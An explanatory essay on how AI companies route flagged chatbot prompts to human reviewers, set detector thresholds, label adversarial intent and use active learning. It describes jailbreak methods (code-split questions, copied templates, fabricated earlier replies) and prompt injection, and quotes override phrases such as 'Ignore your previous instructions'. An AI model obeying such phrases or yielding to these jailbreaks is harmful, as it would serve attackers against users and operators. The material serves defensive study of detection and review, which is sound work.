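# Human review of ambiguous AI prompts and the labelling of adversarial intent

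## How flagged prompts reach a human reviewer

Companies that run AI chatbots screen what people type into them, mostly with automatic detectors. A detector, usually itself a machine-learning model, scores each prompt for how likely it is to be an attack or a request for help with harm. A few of the prompts with inconclusive scores go to a human reviewer, who judges what the sender was trying to do. The company may close the sender's account because of that judgment. It may also use the judgment to train the next detector, so one reading of an ambiguous message can affect how the system treats many later ones.

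Some of these prompts are plain requests for help with fraud or weapons. Others are jailbreaks, which are written to make a model ignore its safety training. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that splits a forbidden question into pieces and scatters them through a computer program for the model to reassemble and answer. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text disguised as instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or a document. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) attributes this vulnerability to language models taking in trusted commands and untrusted text together, with no dependable boundary between them. A reviewer has to distinguish the two attacks because the user whose conversation contains a prompt injection may well be its victim.

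### From score to queue

In an invented case, a user asks a chatbot for a phishing email made to look like it came from a bank's IT desk, and says it is for staff training. Security trainers send such requests, but so do fraudsters who have noticed that mentioning staff training helps. The detector gives the prompt a score of 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The score has no effect until the operator sets a threshold. A common method, which *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) defines formally, is to run the detector on a collection of benign prompts and pick the score that only a chosen share of them, such as 1%, exceed. The detector's true positive rate is the share of malicious prompts that score above the threshold, and its false positive rate is the share of benign prompts that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. *CT0* (2026) reports that, in tests of a cybersecurity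 model, a threshold of 0.3 caught 88.9% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 6.7% of benign ones, while a threshold of 0.2 caught 95.5% and wrongly flagged 16.2%.

An operator can also set two thresholds, allowing prompts that score below the lower one, blocking those above the higher one and sending those in between for further review. *CT0* sends prompts scoring from 0.3 to 0.7 to a slower, more thorough model, which would include the phishing request at 0.55. Akinrele and Gowda describe the same arrangement, with either a more expensive model or a human as the second reviewer.

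In a large service, the second reader is nearly always a model because there are too many flagged prompts for people to read. For a month from December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues tested a two-stage detector for requests connected with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on live traffic to Claude, the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic. The first stage, which uses little compute, passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second, and the whole system marked 0.05% for refusal. Per million exchanges, that is 55,000 second reviews and 500 refusals. At 200 cases per person per day, it would take 275 people a full day to do those second reviews by hand.

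A conversation can continue after a prompt is flagged. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists blocking and action against the account as possible responses, along with milder ones such as adding instructions that steer the model's answer. A user whose phishing request is flagged may therefore get a cautious answer while a record of the exchange goes into the review queue.

Microsoft has published the fullest account of how flagged prompts reach a reviewer, for the OpenAI models it sells through its Azure cloud service. Classifiers assign each harmful prompt or answer a category and a severity. A separate component scores the customer's pattern of use, based on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether there are signs of intent such as repeated jailbreak attempts. An AI model then reviews a sample of the flagged material. A Microsoft employee may review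 the material when the model's confidence falls below a threshold in a complex case, or when automated review is unavailable. User reports also start cases, as Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) notes for the parts of Claude that the act covers.

The human queue is therefore an unrepresentative sample of traffic, with a high proportion of cases that two automated systems have already failed to resolve. It may also hold easier cases, because Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* gives deciding edge cases and auditing the automated systems as the two purposes of its human reviews. Some operators may add prompts chosen for their value as training examples, a practice called active learning.

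### Decision and appeal

At Microsoft, the first reviewer follows written guidelines to confirm or correct the automated finding. The reviewer works on a secured workstation, with access that a manager grants on request. For the phishing request, the deciding evidence is probably outside the prompt. The same user may have asked for lures imitating forty different banks, or may have spent a month drafting slides for a security course. If the guidelines do not settle the case, the reviewer can escalate it to someone with more expertise or authority.

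Outcomes range from no action to closing the account. OpenAI tells users that a warning does not by itself mean a suspension, though continued violations can lead to one. Microsoft emails the customer once it has confirmed abuse. Except in severe or recurring cases, it typically lets the customer explain or fix the problem before it cuts off access.

Users whose accounts are banned can often appeal. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for July to December 2025. About one appeal in thirty succeeded. These figures don't establish an error rate, because appeals amounted to less than 4% of bans, leaving most bans untested, and Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons unrelated to the intent behind a prompt, such as signing up from an unsupported country.

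### One reading, two products

When reviewing the phishing request, the reviewer can produce both a decision about a user and a label for a model. These need different standards of proof, even though they look alike on a form.

A wrong decision about an account harms one person, who may lose work or a service they rely on. The reviewer should therefore require strong evidence about that person, stronger for a ban than for a warning, and leave the account alone when in doubt. Applying the same rule to training labels does damage. Suppose a reviewer thinks it 60% likely that the phishing request came from a fraudster, which is too weak for a ban. If the system labels the prompt benign because no ban followed, the next detector learns that such requests are harmless. The label should record the reviewer's doubt instead, which a graded score can do. Cunningham and colleagues trained their first-stage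 detector on graded scores from a larger model, and it performed about as well as with yes-or-no labels.

Banning an account and labelling a prompt also require different evidence. A reviewer may be right to ban an account because of its history, even if the prompt that triggered the flag would look innocent from anyone else. If the next detector sees only prompts, labelling that one "malicious" wrongly trains it to flag similar prompts from innocent users.

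Labels are also easier to correct than suspensions, which leave customers without the service until they are reversed. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a security benchmark, compared human labels of whether a model's responses showed a successful jailbreak with an automated evaluator's verdicts. Reviewers judged all 84 disputed responses again without seeing either earlier verdict, and they reversed 18 of the human labels. Because this 21% reversal rate comes only from disputed cases, it is little evidence about the other labels. A training set can absorb occasional errors more easily than a consistent bias. If reviewers habitually mistake security professionals' jargon for hostility, a detector trained on their labels will learn to do the same to everyone who writes that way.

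Whether a company reuses flagged material depends on its terms. An archived version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* allowed it to train models for its Trust and Safety team on flagged conversations. Later wording, reproduced by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, excludes flagged conversations from the training opt-out. Microsoft says it does not use customers' prompts to improve its products without their permission.

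### Why most review comes after the answer

Review can happen before or after the model answers, but there is almost no time for it beforehand. The first-stage detector in *CT0* takes about 8 milliseconds per request. A human reviewer who handles 200 cases in an eight-hour day spends nearly two and a half minutes on each, and a case may wait hours in the queue first. Few chat users would accept that delay, and nearly all of those kept waiting would have asked for nothing wrong.

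A later review also has better evidence, because the reviewer can see what the user did next and the model's answer, which sometimes reveals the purpose of the request. Automated checks benefit from running later too. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) points out that monitoring classifiers can outperform real-time ones because they are free of the limits on delay and computing power that apply in real time.

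When a person reviews a flagged prompt after the model has responded, a harmful answer may already have gone out. How much this matters depends on the harm. Anthropic expects that a novice trying to build a weapon of mass destruction would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, so a review the next day can still interrupt the project. Where one answer is enough, only an automatic block helps, and Anthropic acknowledges in the same report that its protection is weaker against threats that need little guidance. People do sometimes review in advance, but they assess customers rather than prompts. Anthropic manually vets users who have a business need for models without the real-time blocks.

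Reviewing prompts later also requires someone to store them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required prompts and outputs for its most capable models to be stored for 30 days, starting June 9, 2026. Business customers objected, and CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the company dropped the requirement in less than three months; OpenAI had by then announced a system for monitoring without retention. Microsoft lets customers with sensitive data apply to turn off human review, but warns that detection may become less accurate.

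### How large the queue gets

The number of reviewers a queue needs depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all prompts that are malicious. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts a day, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are malicious. Its detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, so it flags 950 of the malicious prompts and 9,990 of the other 999,000. The queue therefore receives 10,940 prompts a day, and the detector's precision, the share of flagged prompts that are malicious, is about 9%.

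At 200 cases per reviewer per day, this queue requires about 55 people on duty every day, or a staff of about 77 working five-day weeks. A company that suspended users based on a flag alone would act on more than ten innocent prompts for every malicious one.

Holding everything else fixed and changing only the false positive rate gives this:

| False positive rate | False flags per day | True flags per day | Precision | Reviewers on duty |
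|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 950 | 1.9% | 255 |
| 1% | 9,990 | 950 | 8.7% | 55 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 950 | 49% | 10 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 950 | 90% | 6 |

The arithmetic is simplified. Operators group flags by account, review samples and let models clear the easy cases, which shrinks the queue, while second opinions and escalation enlarge it. The 0.1% base rate is also an assumption. At 0.01%, fewer than one in a hundred flags from a detector with a 1% false positive rate would be correct.

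Test results can hide this problem when most of the test requests are harmful. The two-stage system in *CT0* reached a precision of 98.4% on a test set of 2,000 harmful requests and 210 benign ones, but it wrongly flagged 14.8% of the benign requests. If only 0.1% of requests were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.6%.

The table is also too optimistic because it keeps the catch rate at 95% in every row. Raising the threshold to spare benign prompts lets more malicious ones through. Tehabsim and colleagues measured how many by testing four detectors that use a model's internal signals, on four open chat models and twelve families of jailbreak. With false positives limited to 1%, the best combination caught 41.6% of attacks on average across the families. In the worked example, that would mean about 10,400 flagged prompts, of which 416 would be malicious. Checking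 them would take about as many reviewers as before, and another 584 malicious prompts would not reach a reviewer.

This is why Tehabsim and colleagues want detectors judged at very low false positive rates, and not mainly by AUROC, the usual summary score. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random benign prompt, and it averages over thresholds that include ones with too many false positives for any operator to use. One detector in their study had a mean AUROC of 0.962 but caught only 17.4% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. A small change in the threshold can also greatly change the detection rate. For one family of attacks, which appends a specially built string to a harmful request, detection on one model rose from 11% to 100% as the false positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%, because nearly all of those attacks had scored just below the stricter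 threshold.

A threshold can also produce more false positives in use than the operator intended. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on curated prompts, then applied them to prompts from real users. One detector's false positive rate rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. If the rate for a threshold set at 1% rose by the same factor, the queue that needed 55 reviewers would need about 120 to 275.

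The tolerable false positive rate depends on volume. *One Detector Fits All* (2025), a study of malicious software packages, reports results for one detector at two settings. For the maintainers of PyPI, the public library of Python code, a false positive rate of 0.1% produced about two false alarms a day. For a single company that checked far fewer packages, a rate of 10% produced 1.24 a day, which one engineer could review in a few minutes. A chatbot with a million prompts a day needs a rate near 0.1% or lower, and even at 0.1%, the ten reviewers in the worked example receive about as many harmless prompts as adversarial ones.

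## What a label of adversarial intent claims

Nobody can calculate a detector's precision or false positive rate without first deciding which prompts really were malicious. That decision is harder than it looks, because people use words like "attack" and "malicious" for at least four different claims about a prompt:

- its text contains attack-like wording
- it asks for something harmful
- its sender means harm
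- the attempt would succeed

When a fraudster uses a working jailbreak to request a phishing kit, all four claims are true and the label causes no problems. The prompts sent for human review are those for which only some of the claims are true.

### Labels in use

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, a small detector that developers can run themselves, labels prompts by their wording. It classes a prompt as malicious if it contains an explicit attempt to override a model's earlier instructions, whether or not the prompt is harmful or likely to work. Meta's example is "Ignore your previous instructions", which makes no further request. Meta also recommends the detector for identifying bad actors, but meeting this definition doesn't show that a prompt's writer is one without further evidence. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) also labels prompts by their surface wording,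 using a five-point scale for how harmful they look.

Other datasets label the request. The annotators for *Paved with True Intents* (2026) wrote down the user's apparent goal in one sentence and left out the jailbreak technique. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 115 sets of prompts in which the task stays the same while the apparent purpose changes from benign to dual-use (open to good and bad uses) to malicious. One AI model wrote the prompts, another checked them, and four human annotators accepted nearly all of the intent labels. Because no real user wrote these prompts, "malicious intent" here describes what the wording conveys to a reader. That is enough for testing a model's responses, but a reviewer who uses the same phrase to justify a ban is making a claim about a person.

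Whether an attack succeeds is another separate matter. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared five ways of detecting prompt injections from a model's internal activity. They gave 2,000 injections to each of two open models, Qwen and Gemma, and counted an attack as successful only if the response materially followed the planted instruction, not if it just quoted the injection or warned about it. By that test, 800 attacks succeeded against Qwen and 569 against Gemma.

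The choice of label changed which detector scored best. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction, separated successful attacks on Qwen from benign text with an AUROC of 0.949, but reached only 0.691 for unsuccessful ones. PIShield, whose training labels record only whether an injection is present, scored 0.637 on successful attacks and 0.898 on unsuccessful ones. An operator would therefore prefer PIShield for detecting that someone tried an attack, and Attention Tracker for detecting that the model has followed the injected instruction.

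### Five hard cases

| Case | Attack-like wording | Harmful request | Sender means harm | Would succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security tester with permission | Often | Looks so without the permission | No | Unknown, and often the point of the test |
| Novelist researching a crime | Rarely | Depends on the detail | No | Depends on the detail |
| Student asking about a quoted injection | Yes | No | No | Only if the model obeys the quotation |
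| Curious user copying a known jailbreak | Yes | Depends on the question inside it | Probably not | Depends on the model |
| Malicious user with a polite question | No | Not on its face | Yes | Probably |

The tester's case depends on facts outside the prompt. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), which examines how eight models handle cybersecurity requests, quotes a user who has noticed that their server limits login attempts and asks whether a password-guessing tool can fake its source address, so they can test an attack that seems to come from many places. An intruder could send the same message about somebody else's server. The study classes requests as benign if they have a clear legitimate purpose, ambiguous if the capability is dual-use or the authorisation unclear, and high-risk if they seek potentially harmful operational capabilities. These classes mix facts about the sender's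 situation (purpose and authorisation) with a property of the request (the capability it seeks), so a tester with a signed contract who needs a working exploit could be innocent and still make a high-risk request.

The best clue to the novelist's intent is often a mismatch between the stated purpose and the detail requested. A scene about money laundering needs to be plausible but rarely needs the reporting thresholds of particular banks. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), its description of how it wants Claude to behave, Anthropic asks the model to weigh the value of creative work against the possibility that someone is using it as a shield.

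A student pastes in a sentence telling a model to reveal its hidden instructions, and asks why such sentences work. A detector that looks for the wording will probably flag it. The same sentence would be a real attack if it appeared in a support ticket that an office worker asked a chatbot to summarise. Reviewers who apply a label to "the sender" therefore have to specify whether they mean the author of the words or the person whose account delivered them.

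Someone who copies a famous jailbreak to see if it still works intends to defeat a safeguard. This is adversarial intent in the usual sense, which covers both defeating safeguards and seeking help with harm, and it may justify a warning. But it is weak evidence that the person would hurt anyone. The instructions for an automated intent checker in *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) allow for this by noting that benign requests can also contain jailbreak patterns.

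Malicious users who ask politely are the hardest to catch. A burglar who asks how home alarms behave in a power cut needs no jailbreak and will probably get a helpful answer. Harm can also occur without malice. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) found that AI agents operating computers sometimes did damage while following harmless instructions.

### Why the text cannot settle intent

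The burglar's question illustrates a general argument, which starts from the premise that people with different purposes can send the same words. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, relies on this premise when it pairs single queries with both a harmless and a malicious motive. In one malicious scenario, the person asking plans a crime in a remote area and wants to be able to burn the evidence. Because the researchers supplied the motives, the pairs don't show how common each is, but they do show that both are possible, which is all the premise requires.

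The argument also assumes that a reader who has only the text has the same evidence about everyone who sent it. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a small result with the same structure in *DOUBTPROBE*. Their jailbreak defence condenses each request into a structured summary, then tries to rebuild the request from the summary alone. If two requests differ in an important way but produce the same summary, no method of rebuilding can guarantee restoring the difference for both. Similarly, if two senders with different intentions submit the same prompt, a reader who has only the prompt must give both the same verdict or, if the verdict is chosen at random, the same probability of each verdict.

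If both malicious and benign people send the same prompt, a yes-or-no verdict on it will be wrong about some of them. Even a perfect reader could report only the share of senders who are malicious. Reviewers with better training or more time may estimate that share more accurately, but they still won't be able to tell which senders are malicious.

Most long prompts are unique, but the conclusion still holds for them. The share of senders with adversarial intent becomes a probability based on who tends to write such prompts. Wording can push that probability close to 0 or 1. Anthropic's example, "How do I whittle a knife so that I can kill my sister?", is strong evidence of adversarial intent, even though a few of the people who type it will be joking. Innocent wording is weaker evidence of innocent intent, because a malicious sender can choose it.

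Bayes' rule gives the effect of evidence from outside the text on the probability that a sender is malicious. Suppose 10,000 people send the same prompt and 20 of them are malicious. On the text alone, the chance that any one sender is malicious is 0.2%, or odds of 1 to 499. The reviewer then finds something in an account's history that is 50 times as common among malicious senders as among the rest. Multiplying the odds by 50 gives 50 to 499, which is a probability of 50/549, or about 9%.

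Counting people gives the same answer. If the evidence appears in half of the malicious accounts and 1% of the others, it appears for 10 malicious people and about 100 innocent ones. A company that banned them all would ban about ten innocent people for every malicious one, and would still miss the other ten malicious senders.

I assume for illustration that 20 in 10,000 senders are malicious. Evidence would then have to be 499 times as likely among malicious senders as among others to make malice as likely as not, and nearly 9,500 times as likely to give 95% confidence. Two findings that are each 50 times as likely among malicious senders would together raise the probability to about 83%, but only if they are independent, which they often aren't. A penetration tester's account, for example, may contain both a string of exploit questions and a long list of earlier flags because the same job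 produces both. A company could measure the true share of malicious senders only by learning the purposes of a good sample of senders.

### Rating the answer instead of the person

A label could rate the risk of answering rather than the sender's intent. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue for this approach, which OpenAI used to train GPT-5. They asked o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had trained to refuse malicious requests, for the electrical details of igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. It answered in full when the question read like an engineering problem, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

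Their method scores each training answer from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, then rewards the product of the two, so a fully unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. For requests about wrongdoing, the test under the safety rules is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. In tests on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, the training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and increased helpfulness.

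Rating the answer makes sense for a chatbot, which often has no information about a sender except the message. Anthropic similarly suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending a message and choose its response as a policy for all of them. In the Bayes example, let b be the average benefit of an answer to an honest sender and h the average extra harm that a malicious one could do with it. Answering does more good than harm if 9,980b is greater than 20h, or h is less than 499b. A question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix easily meets this condition, because the answer protects people and is easy to find elsewhere. Serious help with a weapon of mass destruction would not meet it even if only one sender in a million were malicious.

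This calculation still includes intent, as the share of malicious people in the crowd. Yuan and colleagues also consider the individual's stated purpose. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even information that the policy would otherwise allow.

Uppaal and colleagues found that general answers to dual-use prompts were often unsafe even without step-by-step instructions, because they could expose useful mechanisms or weak points. Answers that first turned the request into a safer task were unsafe much less often.

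More importantly, a rating of the answer can't support a decision about the person. If a model declines to write a phishing kit, a label on its answer records no problem, but the person who asked may rephrase the request or split it across several accounts. Whether to warn or ban them depends on what they were trying to do.

### How courts infer purpose

Courts face the same problem whenever an offence depends on intent. In England and Wales, under the Criminal Justice Act 1967, a court need not infer that someone intended a result merely because it was the natural and probable consequence of their actions, and must consider all the evidence. Under the Theft Act 1968, it is an offence to carry an article away from home for use in burglary or theft. Proof that the article was "made or adapted" for such use counts as evidence of the carrier's purpose. If the article is an ordinary screwdriver,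 the prosecution needs other evidence of purpose, such as when and where the person was carrying it.

A jailbreak template is a bit like the adapted tool, and the burglar's polite question is like the screwdriver. The template is probably weaker evidence than the tool, since many people copy jailbreaks out of curiosity. The procedures differ too. A criminal court lets the accused answer the charge before it decides, and convicts only if it is sure. A reviewer may have only logs, and may not hear the user's explanation until an appeal.

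Permission is often easier to prove than intent, because a contract can show that a tester was allowed to attack a particular server, while no document could show what the tester privately wanted. Laws against hacking commonly depend on whether access was authorised. OpenAI's rules for Daybreak, its suite of cybersecurity products, consider both authorisation and intent. They forbid dual-use activity that compromises a system if the user has malicious intent, lacks proper authorisation or exceeds it.

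### What context adds, and what it costs

Earlier messages can reveal a purpose that no single prompt shows, which is why the checker in *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* reads the whole conversation. Earlier messages can also mislead. *Same Request, Different Boundary* presented requests to models directly, after fabricated replies in which the assistant appeared to have already complied, and after a dialogue that broke the task into parts. A model could answer a request after the fabricated replies that it had refused when asked directly. Fabricated replies may also mislead human reviewers, so reviewers need to know which messages in a log the model actually wrote.

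Account history is harder to fake because it takes time to build up, but new accounts have none, and the history on a stolen account is that of its original owner.

Verified identity helps with the tester's case. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives approved security professionals access to models with fewer automatic blocks. Applicants describe their organisation and security work, and attest to security controls. An earlier version of the page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, said that approval could allow dual-use work such as developing exploits, but that prohibited uses would stay blocked. Anthropic judged requests for prohibited uses by their harmfulness, regardless of who was asking.

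OpenAI runs a comparable scheme. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individuals go through a government ID check, bank-style identity checks, and checks on signals such as the health of their device. These checks establish who someone is and perhaps what they do for a living, but a verified professional can still attack a system without permission. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse. If verification were ten times as common among honest senders as among malicious ones, it would cut the 0.2% to about 0.02%. A reviewer would learn very little from a lack of verification, since most honest users never apply.

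Gathering all this evidence reduces people's privacy. To check the history of every sender in the Bayes example, a company would have to open the records of 9,980 innocent people to look for 20 malicious ones. It can open fewer records by checking an account's history only after a serious flag, but it would then miss malicious people whose individual prompts all look harmless. Anthropic requires data retention for its verification programme and, by default, human review of automated flags, though it exempts some organisations. That is a real loss of privacy for a security firm whose prompts describe a client's unrepaired weaknesses. Independent researchers also get less access in return for identifying themselves, because Anthropic offers individuals only its Defense tier and OpenAI does not take individual applications for Daybreak Red, its higher tier.

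### Where a fixed label fails

Training datasets usually leave this context out. For *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from 2023 to study how attacks change over time. They allow the mix of prompts to shift from month to month, but assume that each prompt's label never changes.

This is reasonable for a label about wording, since a template that tells a model to enter "Developer Mode" has the same words in December as in February. It also suits how the researchers built the dataset. Most of the jailbreaks are templates from public websites, into which the researchers inserted randomly chosen harmful questions. These combined prompts have no real sender whose purpose a label could misstate. From one source, the researchers also removed the prompts they classed as benign or borderline, which would have included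 many of the hard cases.

If the label records whether an attempt succeeded, the assumption fails whenever a company retrains its model and an old jailbreak stops working. Piet and colleagues let their detector classify unsuccessful attempts as either adversarial or not, which is sensible for protecting a model that already resists them. A reviewer assessing an account would want to count those attempts, because someone whose jailbreak failed may have had the same intent as someone whose jailbreak worked.

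A label about the sender can be wrong even at a single moment, because two people who send the same prompt may deserve different labels. The share of malicious senders can also change as a jailbreak spreads. For example, a jailbreak might have 1,000 users at first, 200 of them malicious. If curious people copy it over the next few months and raise the total to 10,000, while the number of malicious users stays at 200, the malicious share falls from 20% to 2% even though the text hasn't changed.

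Labels about harmful requests can go out of date when a company rewrites its rules. OpenAI's older policy was to refuse prompts that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The policy that Yuan and colleagues describe allows a broad overview of common car theft methods. A detector trained on labels from the older policy would keep flagging requests that the model may now answer, unless the dataset recorded which policy each labeller had applied.

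## How prompts are chosen for human labelling, and what it gains

A detector trained on outdated labels needs new ones, but people can label only a small fraction of the traffic. Ten annotators, who label examples for training and have no say over users' accounts, might label 2,000 prompts a day in total, or one in 500 on a service that receives a million a day. If they picked those prompts at random and 0.1% of the traffic was malicious, they would see about two malicious prompts a day. Active learning aims to get more from the same effort by using the detector's scores to choose which prompts they label next.

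### Labelling the least certain prompts

The best-known method, uncertainty sampling, picks the prompts whose scores are least decisive. If p(x) is the detector's estimate of the probability that prompt x is malicious, the next prompt to label is the one with the smallest value of |p(x) − 0.5|. The phishing request from the earlier example, which scored 0.55, has a value of 0.05, so it would be labelled before a prompt that scored 0.03, which has a value of 0.47. Some systems instead rank prompts by entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which gives the same order when there are only two labels. An operator that blocks at a different threshold, such as 0.3, can sample around that score, because labels there are most likely to change what the detector blocks.

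The mathematical case for choosing labels this way starts from a simplified problem in which prompts are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1. Prompts to the right of some unknown point are malicious, the rest are benign, and annotators never make mistakes. After n random labels, the point must lie between the rightmost prompt labelled benign and the leftmost labelled malicious, a gap that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) notes that reaching an error rate of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε random labels.

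A learner that can choose which point to have labelled picks the middle of the gap, as uncertainty sampling would. Either label halves the gap, so after n labels it is 1/2ⁿ wide. Reducing the error to 0.1% takes about 1,000 random labels but only 10 chosen ones, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Reducing it to one in a million takes about a million random labels, or 20 chosen ones.

Savings on this scale are rare even in theory. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) mentions one other case, a flat boundary through data spread evenly over a sphere, which doesn't much resemble a set of prompts.

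### How noise shrinks the saving

The halving method also depends on every label being correct. If the first label is wrong, the search permanently discards the half of the line that contains the boundary. If labels are wrong 10% of the time, the chance that ten in a row are correct is only 35%.

Asking several people about each prompt and taking the majority label can correct individual mistakes, but the number of labels needed depends on how reliable the annotators are. If each label is right 90% of the time, a majority of three is right 97% of the time. If each is right 60% of the time, it takes about 65 labels per prompt for the majority to be right 95% of the time, and at 51% it takes nearly 6,800. These figures assume that annotators make mistakes independently, which is false if they all misread the same jargon.

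Theorists call the general problem agnostic active learning, because the learner does not assume that any available rule fits the labels perfectly. Let ν be the error rate of the best available rule, measured against the labels people give, and let ε be the amount by which the learner's error rate may exceed ν. Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that in the worst case an active learner needs at least on the order of ν²/ε² labels. Beygelzimer and colleagues raised this lower bound to dν²/ε², where d measures how flexible the set of rules is. Labelling randomly chosen prompts takes on the order of dν/ε² labels, so in general active learning can guarantee at most a reduction by a factor of about 1/ν.

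For ε = 1%, leaving out d and other constants, the formulas give:

| Noise (ν) | Random labels (ν/ε²) | Chosen labels, at least (ν²/ε²) | Largest saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 25 | 20 times |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 10 times |
| 20% | 2,000 | 400 | 5 times |
| 30% | 3,000 | 900 | 3.3 times |

Halving ε quadruples every label count in the table. In the noiseless problem it costs one more label.

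Even with noisy labels, some of the early progress can still be fast. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford published the first general algorithm for noisy labels in 2006. It achieves exponential savings in labels on the threshold problem, but only at low accuracy, as *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) specifies. Roughly, the halving works while the learner's error is still large compared with the noise. A team building a detector from scratch might therefore see rapid gains from its first few hundred chosen labels, then slower gains that each take many more labels.

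It was long unclear whether active learning always helped when labels were noisy. *Robust Interactive Learning* (2011) showed only that ordinary active learning achieved the extra factor of ν in certain special cases. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) proved that, for every set of rules, active learning multiplies the main term in the number of labels needed for random labelling by a factor proportional to ν. It therefore saves a much smaller share of labels at 30% noise than at 1%. The companies whose systems appear below also used simple heuristics, to which these guarantees don't apply.

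### Prompts that are hard for everyone

The bounds assume a single noise rate for the whole dataset, but the error rate varies by prompt. Almost any annotator can label a recipe request or a crude demand for bomb instructions. Mistakes and disagreements are concentrated in borderline prompts, which are often the ones uncertainty sampling selects.

They are not always the same, because a score near 0.5 can have two causes. The first is that the training data may have contained nothing like the prompt. For example, a new slang term for a drug could confuse a detector but be obvious to an annotator who knows it, and a few labels would then fix the problem. The second is that both malicious and harmless people may send the prompt. If 100 annotators label the phishing request and 55 of them call it malicious, training on those labels teaches the detector to give it a score of 0.55, which is what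 it had before.

An operator can try to tell whether a detector's uncertainty comes from too little labelled data or from an ambiguous prompt by training several detectors on different samples of the data. If the detectors give a prompt widely different scores, such as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, more labels will probably help. If they all score it about 0.5, the prompt itself is more likely to be ambiguous. The operator can also collect two or three labels for a prompt and stop paying for more if they conflict.

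*Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) gives the theoretical version of this advice. It describes how active learning tends to be "noise-seeking", requesting labels for examples whose answers are close to random. Its algorithm can decline to classify such examples, for a penalty slightly below that of guessing. It provably abstains only where the true label is close to a coin flip, and being able to abstain lets it regain an exponential reduction in the number of labels it needs. An AI company would still need someone to decide what happens to the prompts on which the algorithm abstains.

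### Deferring to a person

A human reviewer may do no better than the system on an ambiguous prompt. Learning to defer is a family of methods that take this into account. The system estimates both its own chance of error on a case and the reviewer's, and hands the case over only if that lowers the expected loss.

Let p be the probability that a sender is malicious, A the loss from acting against an innocent sender and B the loss from letting a malicious one through. Without a reviewer, the system takes whichever option has the lower expected loss. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − p)A, and doing nothing has an expected loss of pB. With a reviewer, the expected loss is r + (1 − p)fA + pmB, where r is the cost of the review, f is the share of innocent senders the reviewer wrongly labels malicious and m is the share of malicious senders the reviewer misses.

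In the phishing example, p = 0.55, either kind of mistake is a loss of 10 units, and a review is a loss of 1. If the system decides alone, the expected loss is 4.5. A reviewer who is wrong 20% of the time reduces it to 3, so the case should go to the reviewer. A reviewer who is wrong 40% of the time raises it to 5, so the system should decide alone. The detector's score is the same in both cases, so a rule based only on the score would treat them the same way. As Microsoft describes it, its practice of passing on complex cases when its model's confidence is low is a rule of this kind.

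The cases worth deferring may not be near 0.5 either. If a missed attack carries a loss of 100 units and a wrongful restriction still carries a loss of 10, allowing and restricting a request have the same expected loss at p = 1/11, or about 9%. At that point, the expected loss is about 9.1 without review and about 4.6 with the reviewer who has a 20% error rate. At p = 0.55, the system can restrict the request for an expected loss of 4.5, while review would raise it to 12.9, mostly because of attacks that the reviewer would mistakenly allow.

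In practice, f and m are hard to measure. They have to be error rates on prompts like this one, since a reviewer who is 95% accurate overall may be close to guessing on dual-use questions. Measuring them requires knowing what the senders wanted, which a company seldom learns. The calculation also leaves out the label's value as training data. A review that loses money on one prompt could still be worthwhile if the label helps train the detector to handle thousands of similar ones.

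### Finding rare attacks

For companies that build these systems, the scarcity of harmful examples is usually a more basic problem than ambiguity. OpenAI had this problem when it built the moderation classifier it released in 2022. In a sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained threatening hate. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company found more harmful examples. The classifier is old, and its categories describe content such as violence and harassment, not intent, but few companies have published a labelling process in such detail.

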